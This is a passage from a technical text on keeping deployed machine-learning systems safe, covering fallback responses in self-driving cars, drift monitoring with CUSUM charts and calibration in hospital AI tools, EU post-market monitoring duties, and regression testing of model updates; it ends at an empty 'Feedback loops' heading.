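Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if novelty is rare. Suppose that a detector catches 95 percent of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar ones, and that 1 input in 1,000 is novel. For every 100,000 inputs, the results are:

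| | Inputs | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9 percent, are genuine. If the detector performs only as well as the best one tested by Rozumnyi and colleagues, about 49 alarms are genuine and 4,995 are still false. A car that checks ten images per second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, so it can't stop for each one.

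To make half the alarms genuine while still catching 95 percent of novel inputs, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more novel inputs.

Engineers could instead require an alarm in three images in a row. If errors in successive images were independent, the detector would still catch 0.95³, or 86 percent, of novel objects, and false alarms would fall to 0.05³, or about 12 in 100,000 familiar inputs. But an odd shadow that causes a false alarm in one image is usually still there in the next. If half of the false alarms persist through all three images, about 2,500 in 100,000 remain. Adding a different sensor helps more, because a shadow that causes false alarms with a camera doesn't affect lidar.

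Whether a response to an alarm is sensible depends on how much disruption it causes. Slowing down slightly is acceptable even if nearly every alarm is false, but an emergency stop is not. Systems usually need several responses, starting with the least disruptive.

### Slowing down and sensing again

When a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies committee recommends that it slow down and move closer, since it may be able to identify the object from there. At night it could also brighten its headlights. If the object is novel and looks capable of moving, the car should give it a very wide margin.

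Slowing down gives the car more time to look. Suppose it is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 60 metres to stop, so if it has 100 metres available, it can continue at constant speed for 2 seconds before it must brake. If it instead slows gently at 2 m/s², it reaches 10 metres per second after 5 seconds, with 25 metres left. It then needs only 17.5 metres to stop, which leaves another 0.75 seconds to decide, for a total of 5.75 seconds instead of 2.

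Slowing down gives a self-driving car more time to identify an object, which helps if the object was distant or badly lit. A new kind of object will still be unfamiliar up close, but the car can measure its size and speed and avoid it without knowing what it is. On a fast road, slowing down also increases the risk that another vehicle hits the car from behind.

### Switching to a simpler controller

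The *simplex architecture* protects a system from errors in a complex controller by keeping a simple one ready. Engineers developed it in the 1990s so that they could try out new control software on working machines. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, which may be a neural network and normally runs the system
- a baseline controller, which performs worse but is simple enough to verify
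- a monitor, which hands control to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

The timing of the switch is critical. Suppose that the baseline controller of a car does nothing but brake in its lane. For a stationary obstacle, the monitor needs to calculate

required distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, including the time until the monitor's next check, and a is the braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the result is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The advanced controller may drive as it likes while the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. When the distance falls to 50 metres, the monitor switches.

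With this design, engineers need to verify only the monitor and the baseline controller, which can be small enough for formal verification. The design also suits end-to-end driving models, because the monitor needs only the position and speed of the car and of nearby objects.

The proof holds only if the measurements and assumptions are correct. If the sensors miss the obstacle, the monitor never switches. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 90 metres to stop, so a monitor designed for dry roads switches 40 metres too late. In dense traffic there may also be no safe simple controller, since braking hard can cause a rear-end collision and steering around an obstacle requires the same perception as ordinary driving.

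### Entering a minimal risk condition

When a system can't continue, it should enter its *minimal risk condition*, a safe state such as a stop at the roadside. In Dietterich's outline of safety engineering, designers choose this state while planning the safeguards, before they build the system. The right state depends on the application. A program that reads scans can withhold its answer and refer the patient to a doctor. A software agent can stop before its next action, and permission limits can restrict what it could have done before stopping. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so it has to divert and land.

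Stopping a vehicle has its own risks. Suppose that 1.9 percent of alarms are genuine, as in the table, and that continuing after a genuine alarm leads to a serious crash once in 1,000 times. Continuing after an average alarm then carries a risk of 1.9 in 100,000. If a stop on the hard shoulder leads to a serious crash once in 100,000 times, stopping is slightly safer. If there is no shoulder and a stop in a traffic lane leads to a serious crash once in 10,000 times, stopping is about five times as dangerous as continuing. A car therefore needs several ways of stopping to choose from, and sometimes the best choice is to drive slowly to a safer place.

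Pulling over can also be the wrong response. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. This planned manoeuvre is safe in most situations, but the car had misread this one.

A car that pulls over needs to detect the roadside, possibly with the component that just failed. Designers can reduce this dependence by having the car continuously plan a stopping path while its sensors work, so it can follow the latest path if they fail.

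### Calling a human

Human help takes time. A car at 30 metres per second (67 mph) covers 150 metres while a passenger spends five seconds looking up, understanding the scene and taking the wheel. The passenger can therefore take over in time for the end of a motorway section or approaching fog, but not for an object that appears 60 metres ahead.

People also rely too much on systems that usually work. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. If a car needs its driver's help once in 10,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would supervise it for an average of ten months before it first needed help, and by then would have learned that watching the road makes no difference. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, whose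 job was to watch the road, was looking at a phone.

Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem. A doctor who checks the 5,090 flagged cases in the table would find nothing unusual in 98 percent of them and might start dismissing them quickly. Making genuine cases more common helps with both problems. Airport scanners, for example, insert artificial images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage, which keeps staff alert and shows which of them miss threats. Hospitals can also ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the program's.

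Remote staff can serve many vehicles at once because most vehicles need no help most of the time. Suppose ten people support 1,000 cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so the team can answer 20 requests per minute. If each car asks for help once every two hours, about eight requests arrive per minute, well within the team's capacity. But if one event makes 500 cars ask for help in the same minute, the last car waits 25 minutes.

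Unfamiliar situations often affect many cars at once, as the San Francisco power failure did, so a company that staffs for average demand may have too few people when requests for help peak and each answer is also likely to take longer. The company can prepare by testing its staff in a simulated citywide failure, limiting the number of cars per employee and giving cars a safe way to leave the road without an answer.

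## Monitoring performance after deployment

Novelty detectors and ODD checks test one input at a time. They can't show that a program's error rate has risen from 5 to 8 percent, because each case may look ordinary. *Drift*, a distribution shift that develops after deployment, often becomes visible only when someone compares many cases over weeks or months.

### What can be watched

| Signal | Example | When it is available | Needs the true outcome? |
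|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with a missing blood test | Immediately | No |
| Outputs | Share of scans that the program flags | Immediately | No |
| Confidence | Average stated confidence | Immediately | No |
| Overrides | Doctors who reject an answer, drivers who take the wheel | Seconds to days | No |
| Near misses | A car that almost hits a pedestrian | Seconds to days | No |
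| Outcomes | Whether a patient developed sepsis | Hours to months | Yes |
| Harm | Injuries, deaths, treatment that came too late | Days to years | Yes |

Only outcomes and harm show directly whether the system was right. Of the other signals, overrides come closest, because a doctor who rejects an answer gives an opinion on it within minutes. However, the doctor may be mistaken, and the number of overrides also falls when doctors stop checking the system's answers.

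Operators can estimate a component's error rate from its confidence, without waiting for outcomes. If the component is calibrated, the average of 1 − confidence over many cases equals its expected error rate. When average confidence falls from 95 to 92 percent, for example, the estimated error rate rises from 5 to 8 percent. The estimate becomes less accurate as calibration worsens.

### Late and missing outcomes

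The delay before an outcome is known depends on the task. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. One predicts whether a patient will need intensive care within 24 hours, and staff know the answer within three days. For a system that predicts sepsis, the diagnosis takes 3 to 14 days to reach the records. For a system that supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, confirmation takes two to eight weeks.

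The first outcomes to arrive are often not typical. Doctors confirm obvious cases of sepsis faster than doubtful ones, so last week's error rate looks too low if analysts calculate it from the cases confirmed so far. They can avoid this by waiting the same length of time, such as eight weeks, before evaluating each week's predictions.

Hospitals never learn some patients' outcomes, because the program influences which patients doctors examine. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and flags 100 of them, and biopsies find cancer in 60 of those patients. Among the other 900 patients, 9 have a cancer that nobody looks for. The program found 60 of 69 cancers, or 87 percent, but the hospital's records show that it flagged every known cancer. If it later finds only 30 of 69 cancers, the records will still show a detection rate of 100 percent, although the fall in positive biopsies may raise suspicion.

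### Testing whether the inputs have changed

When true outcomes are missing, many teams monitor inputs, which are available immediately. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes drift in inputs and predictions as a common stand-in for performance in this situation.

A *two-sample test* compares a reference sample, such as patients from the validation period, with a recent one. It measures whether the two differ by more than chance would explain if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single quantity, such as age. For every value, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that value, and D is the largest gap between the two shares. With n cases in one sample and m in the other, the test raises an alarm at the 5 percent level if

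D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

With 1,000 patients in each sample, the limit for D is 0.061. If 40 percent of the reference patients were 60 or younger and 50 percent of recent patients are, D is at least 0.10 and the test raises an alarm.

Engineers can compare the features that a neural network computes for old and new images, or train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If the classifier does better than chance on images it was not trained on, the samples differ.

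These tests become too sensitive when samples are large. With 100,000 patients in each, the limit falls to 0.006, and a change from 40 to 41 percent sets off the alarm. A hospital that tests 50 inputs every week at the 5 percent level will also get two or three alarms a week when nothing has changed. Stricter tests reduce these false alarms but detect real changes later. Testing each input separately can also miss changes in how inputs are combined. For example, old patients with high blood pressure can become more common while the distributions of age and blood pressure each stay the same.

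Even a large, real change in the inputs can be harmless. The scan-reading model from the earlier example has an error rate of 1 percent on common cases and 30 percent on rare ones. If rare cases fall from 1 percent of patients to 0.1 percent, a test on enough scans will detect the change, but the model's overall error rate drops from 1.29 to 1.03 percent.

In concept shift, the right answer changes while the inputs look the same. In 2016, international guidelines replaced the definition of sepsis, a change that no test on patients' inputs could have detected. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, report that models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one.

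Fosset and colleagues also distinguish a model's performance from its benefit to patients. Doctors may ignore a model's predictions once they become less useful, so patients lose nothing. A model can also stay accurate but stop helping patients because staff have changed their routines and no longer act on its alerts. An input alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself justify withdrawing a system.

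### The CUSUM chart

When outcomes are available, a simple way to monitor the error rate is to raise an alarm if one week's figure is too high. This works for sudden failures but is poor at finding a small rise that persists. The *CUSUM chart* (short for "cumulative sum") adds up small excesses over time. Factories have used it for quality control since the 1950s. Its value after reading t is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

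Here x(t) is the latest error rate, the baseline is the normal error rate, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Each reading above baseline + k raises the sum S, and each reading below it lowers S, which never goes below zero. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h.

Suppose a program's weekly error rate rises from 5 to 8 percent, with k = 1.5 percentage points and h = 6. Each week adds 8 − 5 − 1.5 = 1.5 points to the sum, so S rises to 1.5, 3, 4.5 and then 6, which sets off the alarm at the fourth weekly reading. A jump to 15 percent would add 8.5 points and set off the alarm at once. A rise to 6 percent would subtract half a point each week, so the chart would detect it only by chance. Designers usually set k to half the smallest rise they want to detect, which is 3 points here.

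The limit h is a compromise between detecting problems quickly and avoiding false alarms. If the program handles 100 cases a week, its measured error rate often varies by 2 points by chance, and the chart gives a false alarm roughly every two years. With 500 cases a week, designers could lower h to 3 and get the alarm after two readings, with hardly any false alarms.

Delays in outcomes add to these times. If outcomes take eight weeks to arrive, the alarm with h = 6 comes about twelve weeks after the error rate rose. By then, at 500 cases a week, the program will have made about 180 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

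### Calibration drift in four clinical systems

Kopanitsa followed the four systems for 18 to 24 months, which is unusually long for a study of unchanged models. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions in that time, and its model, inputs and alarm thresholds stayed the same throughout.

He measured two properties. AUROC, which also served to compare novelty detectors, here shows how well a system ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The *calibration slope* measures whether the predicted risks are as extreme as they should be. It comes from fitting the equation

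log-odds of true risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of predicted risk

where the log-odds of a risk p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A perfectly calibrated system has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. If the slope is 0.71 and the intercept is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 80 percent have a true risk of about 73 percent, and patients with a predicted risk of 5 percent have a true risk of about 11 percent.

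| System | Calibration slope before release | First 6 months | Later | AUROC before release | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: need for intensive care | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| B: sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| D: 30-day risk from CT and MR scans | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

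In Systems A and B, the calibration slope fell by 0.13 within six months while AUROC fell by only 0.01. A hospital that monitored AUROC alone would have noticed the problem late. The delay matters because staff act on thresholds. If a ward reviews every patient above 20 percent predicted risk, poor calibration changes who gets a review even when the ranking of patients is still right.

System D only partly fits the pattern. Its AUROC dropped by 0.03 in the first six months, when the uncertainty range for its calibration slope still included 1. Over the whole period its AUROC fell by 0.07, more than any other system's, so hospitals need to watch both AUROC and calibration. The results also suggest that average confidence is a poor way to estimate errors, since calibration drifted in all four systems.

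The most likely explanation is the increase in missing inputs when the systems made their predictions, mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed. Missing inputs were associated with a lower calibration slope, with standardised associations of −0.42 in System A and −0.38 in System B. The associations with changes in patient demographics were much weaker, at −0.05 and −0.04.

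Kopanitsa recommends monitoring missing and late inputs as an early warning, then using outcomes to confirm the problem. This is sensible because a hospital can count missing inputs on the same day. But he presents the links as associations, not proof of cause, and four systems at one organisation can't show how fast models decline elsewhere.

### Warnings that prevent the outcome they predicted

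A correct warning can make a prediction program look inaccurate, because clinicians may act on it and prevent the predicted event. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) examine this problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*.

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 80 would deteriorate without extra treatment. A program flags 100 patients, including 60 of those 80. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 60.

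| | Without extra treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Deteriorating patients whom the program flagged | 60 of 80 (75%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 880 of 900 (98%) | 880 of 900 (98%) |

The model has not changed, but its warnings now seem to be wrong 70 percent of the time. If the treatment saved all 60 patients, all 100 warnings would be recorded as false alarms. Retraining the model on these records would teach it that high-risk patients are safe.

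Ansari and colleagues showed the size of this effect by adding simulated treatments to the records of a published hospital model. Its measured performance fell sharply as the treatments became more frequent and effective. In another simulation, raising the treatment rate by 16 percentage points made the share of correct warnings look about 65 percent lower than it was.

Hospitals could withhold the program's output for a few randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. The result would be reliable, but once staff depend on the program, withholding it may put those patients at risk. Hospitals could also track whether fewer patients deteriorate, but that also depends on factors such as the season, other changes in care and whether staff trust the program.

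Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many patients would have deteriorated without the program. First, the hospital estimates how much the treatment lowers a treated patient's risk. It then uses the change in the treatment rate to work out what share of all patients the program saved, and corrects the records:

true share of correct warnings = recorded share + (share of all patients saved / share of patients flagged)

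In the example, the program raised the share of patients treated from 0 to 10 percent, and treatment lowered a treated patient's risk by 30 percentage points. The program therefore saved 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 percent of all patients. The corrected figure is 0.30 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.60, which is right.

In simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones, but the method depends on the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed that treatment lowers risk by 20 points, it would calculate 50 percent instead of 60. It couldn't detect the mistake from its records, because a worse program that correctly flagged 40 patients, combined with a treatment that saved 10 of them, would also leave 30. The method also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

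A simpler check uses the last row of the table. Treatment that follows a warning doesn't affect unflagged patients, so a hospital can track how many of them deteriorate (here 20 of 900) without knowing how well the treatment works. A rise could mean that the program is missing more cases, or that patients have become sicker in general. The check fails if staff give unflagged patients less attention than before.

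### A monitoring service for two hospital groups

Most hospitals buy AI programs from several companies and lack the staff to build a monitor for each. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a shared monitoring platform at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. The platform analyses images inside each hospital and sends only summary figures to a central dashboard. They ran two commercial chest X-ray programs on 898 old X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other.

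FAMOS monitors a model's inputs and outputs, and the people who use them. For inputs, it converts each X-ray into a list of features and measures how far these lie from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust, and most of the flagged images had quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. Luis and colleagues set the threshold so that somewhat under 10 percent of the hospital's own images would exceed it, so the number flagged means little.

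For outputs, FAMOS uses a CUSUM chart that allows for differences between patients. A statistical model first estimates the probability p that the program would report a certain finding, given the patient's age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart then adds

- ln(2 / (1 + p)) if the program reports the finding
- ln(1 / (1 + p)) if it does not.

If p is 10 percent, a report adds 0.60 to the sum and the absence of one subtracts 0.10. If p is 50 percent, these amounts are 0.29 and 0.41. The sum rises fastest when the program reports findings in patients who seldom have them. A second chart tests for a halving of the odds. The method doesn't require true outcomes, but it can't distinguish a faulty program from a real change in how common a disease is.

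The charts signalled changes in three findings for one program and in one finding for the other. Some of these signals may be false alarms. Each chart had a 5 percent probability of a false alarm, so a program with 20 findings and two charts for each would produce two false alarms on average.

Four readers at each trust also accepted or rejected the programs' answers on 180 X-rays each, in ten sessions over three months. At the first trust, agreement stayed at about 72 percent. At the second, the fitted rate rose from about 70 to 83 percent. The readers there may have learned when to trust the programs, or they may have become less careful (automation bias). The study can't tell which, because it had no independent correct answers. No individual reader's agreement changed by more than chance allows. Still, anyone who monitors overrides could miss a program getting worse if readers are also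 rejecting fewer of its answers.

The study aimed to show that such a platform can run inside hospitals, and its results support that. It doesn't show how many real faults the platform would catch, because Luis and colleagues had no known faults to test it against. The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the team collected the second trust's data too late, so the input and output results cover only the first trust. A hospital that waits eight weeks for a diagnosis would have the same problem if it kept its monitoring records for only 30 days.

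### Random audits when no human reads the result

When a program works without human review, there are no overrides to monitor. Chest X-rays are the leading example, since they make up about 40 percent of medical imaging and many are normal. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses letting a program report the normal ones without a radiologist. An Oxipit product has European approval for this use, but UK rules prohibit it for now because a human must sign every report.

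Hospitals usually find errors by comparing one reader's report with another's, which is impossible if no person has read the image. Doctors and patients can still report harm, but few people report problems with medical devices. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the program has called normal.

Suppose a program reports 20,000 X-rays a year as normal and radiologists check 1,000 of them. If they find two missed abnormalities, the best estimate is 40 misses for the year, but the 95 percent range runs from about 5 to 145. If they find none, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent, or 60 misses. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 audited X-rays without a miss, so small audits can detect a serious decline in performance but not a slight one.

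The audit sample has to be random. If radiologists check only the X-rays that a doctor has questioned, they learn little about the rest. They can check cases where the program was unsure more often, as long as they weight each result to correct for this, as in importance sampling. A hospital can also mix the audit images into radiologists' ordinary work, so that the radiologists don't know the program has already called those images normal.

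An audit uses an expert's opinion in place of an outcome that would have come late or never, but experts also miss things and disagree about what "normal" means. Calling an image with an old, harmless scar normal is an error under one definition and not under another, so the hospital must settle on a definition before it counts misses. Audits also expose radiologists to normal images, which matters because those who see only abnormal ones may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like.

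### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that almost caused harm. Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has one injury and 50 near misses for every million miles it drives. In 100,000 miles, its operator expects 5 near misses and 0.1 injuries. If the danger doubles, the operator will see about 10 near misses over the next 100,000 miles, but probably still no injury. As with minor crashes, the method assumes that the ratio of near misses to injuries stays about the same.

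On the road, engineers can define a near miss by the time to collision:

time to collision = distance / closing speed

A car 8 metres from a pedestrian and approaching at 10 metres per second would reach them in 0.8 seconds. An operator might record every encounter in which this time falls below 1.5 seconds.

Many monitors count only what the system itself did, such as hard braking. If a car turns across a pedestrian crossing without detecting a woman on it, and she jumps back onto the kerb, the car's records will look like those of an ordinary turn, because the car did not brake, nobody took control and there was no contact. This event is more worrying than one in which the car braked hard, because none of the car's safeguards worked and only the pedestrian prevented the collision.

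To find such events, engineers can search recordings for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who suddenly changed speed or direction near the car, and calculate whether their paths would have crossed the car's if they hadn't. If the car never detected a person, its list of objects won't include them, so the search needs a second detector that runs on the stored video. This detector can be larger and slower than the one in the car, and it can also use images from after the event. Complaints and street cameras may reveal cases that both detectors missed.

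If a hospital's program overlooks bleeding on a brain scan but a nurse notices the patient's slurred speech in time, the patient recovers and the outcome data show no harm. Such a near miss becomes known only if staff report it, and the number of reports rises when staff become more willing to write them. An operator can therefore use a CUSUM chart for near misses that software counts the same way every week, but reports from people are mainly useful for discovering new kinds of failure.

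### What practitioners find hardest

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on monitoring, 37 academic and 57 from elsewhere, such as company websites and blogs. The most common complaint, made in 31 sources, was that the cause of a problem is hard to find. For example, a rise in the share of missing blood tests could have several causes, each the responsibility of a different department: the laboratory may have become slower, a new form may have dropped a field, or the program may now run earlier in the day.

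Almost as many sources, 30, described gaps in skills and organisation, including unclear responsibility for monitoring. Choosing what to monitor came next with 19, followed by missing or late outcomes and poorly set alarms with 15 each. These counts measure how often sources mention a problem, not how much damage it does. Many of the sources are websites of companies that sell monitoring tools.

Software already handles most detection and alerting, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating alarms. This suggests that better drift tests would help less than clear rules on who responds to an alarm and how. Kopanitsa argues that hospitals should link each alarm in advance to a response, such as an investigation, recalibration or suspension, and share responsibility between clinical staff, IT departments and developers.

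Evidence that monitoring works is limited. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions. Only nine evaluated monitoring in live use.

### The legal duty in the European Union

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime and to check that they still meet the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include those used for hiring or credit scoring and many AI components of medical devices. The article doesn't cover driverless cars, because the Act leaves vehicle regulation to separate safety laws.

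Providers must include a monitoring plan in their technical documentation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the European Commission to publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers no longer have to follow the Commission's template, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Article 72's monitoring duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists the duty as in force for AI in certain regulated products. But the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to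 check. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. Until those dates, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor, so the duty will probably not take full effect before then.

Many existing systems may be exempt even then. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

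## Updating a deployed system

When monitoring shows that a system has got worse, its operator has to find and fix the cause. The National Academies committee considers this a requirement for any system in an open world. If a self-driving car encounters a new kind of vehicle, for example, its developers need to collect data on that vehicle for training and verification, retrain the perception software, and change the path planning so that the car responds sensibly. An update can introduce new errors, so much of the update loop consists of checks.

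### From the alarm to a retrained model

| Step | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Whether to investigate | Drift alarms, overrides, near misses, complaints |
| Diagnosis | What went wrong, and whether retraining is the right repair | Error rates by site, equipment and user group |
| Containment | Which conditions to exclude until the repair is ready | Error rates inside and outside the affected conditions |
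| Data collection | Which new examples to collect, and how many | The diagnosis and a learning curve |
| Retraining | Which candidate version to test | Errors on held-back examples, old and new |
| Regression tests | Whether the candidate may run on live data | Case-by-case comparison with the old version |
| Silent run | Whether the candidate may affect anyone | Live cases on which the two versions disagree |
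| Staged release | Whether to extend the new version to more users | Overrides and outcomes under both versions |
| Rollback | Whether to return to the old version | Limits that the team set before release |

Suppose that a group of hospitals uses a program to look for fractures on 500 X-rays a week. Its error rate is normally 5 percent, and a CUSUM chart shows that it has risen to 8 percent. Engineers break the errors down by patient age, body part and equipment. They find that the rate is still 5 percent on the old scanners but 17 percent on a new model, which now takes a quarter of the X-rays:

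0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 17% = 8%

Retraining may not be the right fix. If a new scanner differs only in the contrast setting it uses to store images, converting the images solves the problem without changing the model.

In the meantime, the hospitals narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to the old scanners, and radiologists read the other 125 X-rays a week without the program. The error rate on the remaining X-rays returns to 5 percent. If the errors are dangerous, the hospitals should suspend the program without waiting to learn the cause, and bring it back for the old scanners once the breakdown shows it is reliable there.

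At 125 X-rays a week, collecting 2,000 labelled examples from the new scanner takes 16 weeks. Collecting only the X-rays that the program got wrong would be easier, but if most of those errors were missed fractures, the model might learn the shortcut that any image from the new scanner shows a fracture. The engineers therefore need a representative sample, and a separate team keeps part of it for testing.

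A retrained component needs to be approved again. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021) describes a scheme in which each component passes a review before it moves up a level, and the whole system is only as mature as its least mature component. One retrained component that has not repeated its reviews therefore holds back the entire system.

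### Negative flips

Regression tests check whether an update has broken something that used to work. For example, the engineers could run both versions on 10,000 archived X-rays from the old scanners.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

On 10,000 cases, the old version makes 500 errors and the new one 400, so accuracy rises from 95 to 96 percent. The new version fixes 300 of the old errors but makes 200 new ones. These 200 cases, which the old version got right, are called *negative flips*, and the negative flip rate is 2 percent.

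The accuracy figures can't reveal this, because

change in accuracy = share of errors fixed − share of negative flips

The same gain of one percentage point could come from 100 fixes and no new errors, or from 500 fixes and 400 new errors.

An update that improves accuracy can still do harm if the new errors are more serious than the old ones. If the 300 fixed errors were false alarms and the 200 new ones are missed fractures, patients are probably worse off. The new errors may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose 500 of the X-rays show children, and these include 60 negative flips but only 10 fixes. The error rate for children then rises by 10 percentage points, even though the overall rate falls.

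Users also learn where a program is weak. Suppose doctors catch 80 percent of its errors on the kinds of X-ray where they expect it to fail, and 20 percent elsewhere. The old version makes 500 errors, all of the expected kind, so doctors miss 100. The new version makes 200 of those errors and 200 new ones on X-rays where doctors don't expect it to fail, so they miss 40 of the old errors and 160 of the new. The program makes a fifth fewer errors, but doctors miss twice as many. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) argues that reducing inconsistencies between versions can matter as much in practice as reducing the overall error.

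A regression test should limit negative flips in each group of cases and set stricter limits where errors are more severe. A limit of zero would block almost every update, including many that prevent far more harm than they cause.

### Training methods that reduce flips

Yan and colleagues proposed *focal distillation*, which penalises the new version during training for departing from the old version's predictions. The penalty is larger on examples that the old version got right:

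cost = ordinary training cost + λ × w × difference from the old version's prediction

Here λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and w might be 6 if the old version was right and 1 if it was wrong. This leaves the new version fairly free to change answers that the old version got wrong.

Some flips happen by chance, because two models trained on the same data from different random starting points make somewhat different mistakes. Averaging the predictions of several models cancels part of this variation. Yan and colleagues found that using such an ensemble as the reference model reduced negative flips further without affecting the new model's accuracy. Running many models for every prediction takes a lot of computation, but *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the parameters of several new models into a single model reduced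 flips as much as running all of them.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that adding classes makes negative flips especially likely. A model's *margin* on an example is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the other classes. If engineers add "unicycle rider" to a detector that knows pedestrians and cyclists, the model has one more class to confuse with each pedestrian, and a small shift in scores can now change the answer. The paper's method trains the new model to preserve the margins of the old classes. This matters in an open world, where adding a class is often the reason for an update.

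Teaching a model to withhold answers can also make it refuse questions it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) leaves the model's answers unchanged and adds only the option to refuse. It sets the refusal threshold according to how many correct answers the model would lose on held-out images.

Operators could also keep the old version and use it for the cases most likely to flip, if they could identify those cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible warning signs in language models, including how much the new version's output differed from the old one's. None worked in every setting. For now, operators can use regression tests to measure how often flips occur, but they can't reliably predict which cases will flip.

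### Forgetting

A model that continues training only on new data can lose abilities that it had before. This happens because the same parameters serve old and new cases. Suppose that a truck's controller calculates its braking when a car cuts in as

braking = a + b × signal

where the signal is 1 if the car used its indicator and 0 if it did not. For cars that signal, the right braking is 2 m/s², and the controller has learned a = 1 and b = 1 from recordings in which every car signalled. Engineers then collect cut-ins without a signal, for which the right braking is 3 m/s².

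If they train only on the new cases, a rises from 1 to 3, while b stays at 1 because the signal is always 0 in the new data. The controller now brakes at 3 + 1 = 4 m/s² for cars that signal, twice as hard as it should, and a vehicle behind may hit the truck. The controller can learn both cases, since a = 3 and b = −1 gives the right braking for each. Training on old and new examples together finds these values.

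Mixing old examples into the new training data is the simplest way to keep an updated system from losing earlier abilities. In the AdvSim experiments, the driving system P3 was trained on both ordinary and altered traffic scenes, and it did not get worse at the ordinary ones. The method requires developers to keep the old data, which privacy rules or storage limits may prevent.

If the old data are gone, developers can average the old and new parameters. In the braking example, the average of the old values (1, 1) and the new ones (3, 1) is (2, 1). The controller then brakes at 3 m/s² for cars that signal and 2 m/s² for those that don't, which spreads the error across both cases and leaves each rate off by 1 m/s². Training on both sets of data would remove the error.

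### Feedback loops

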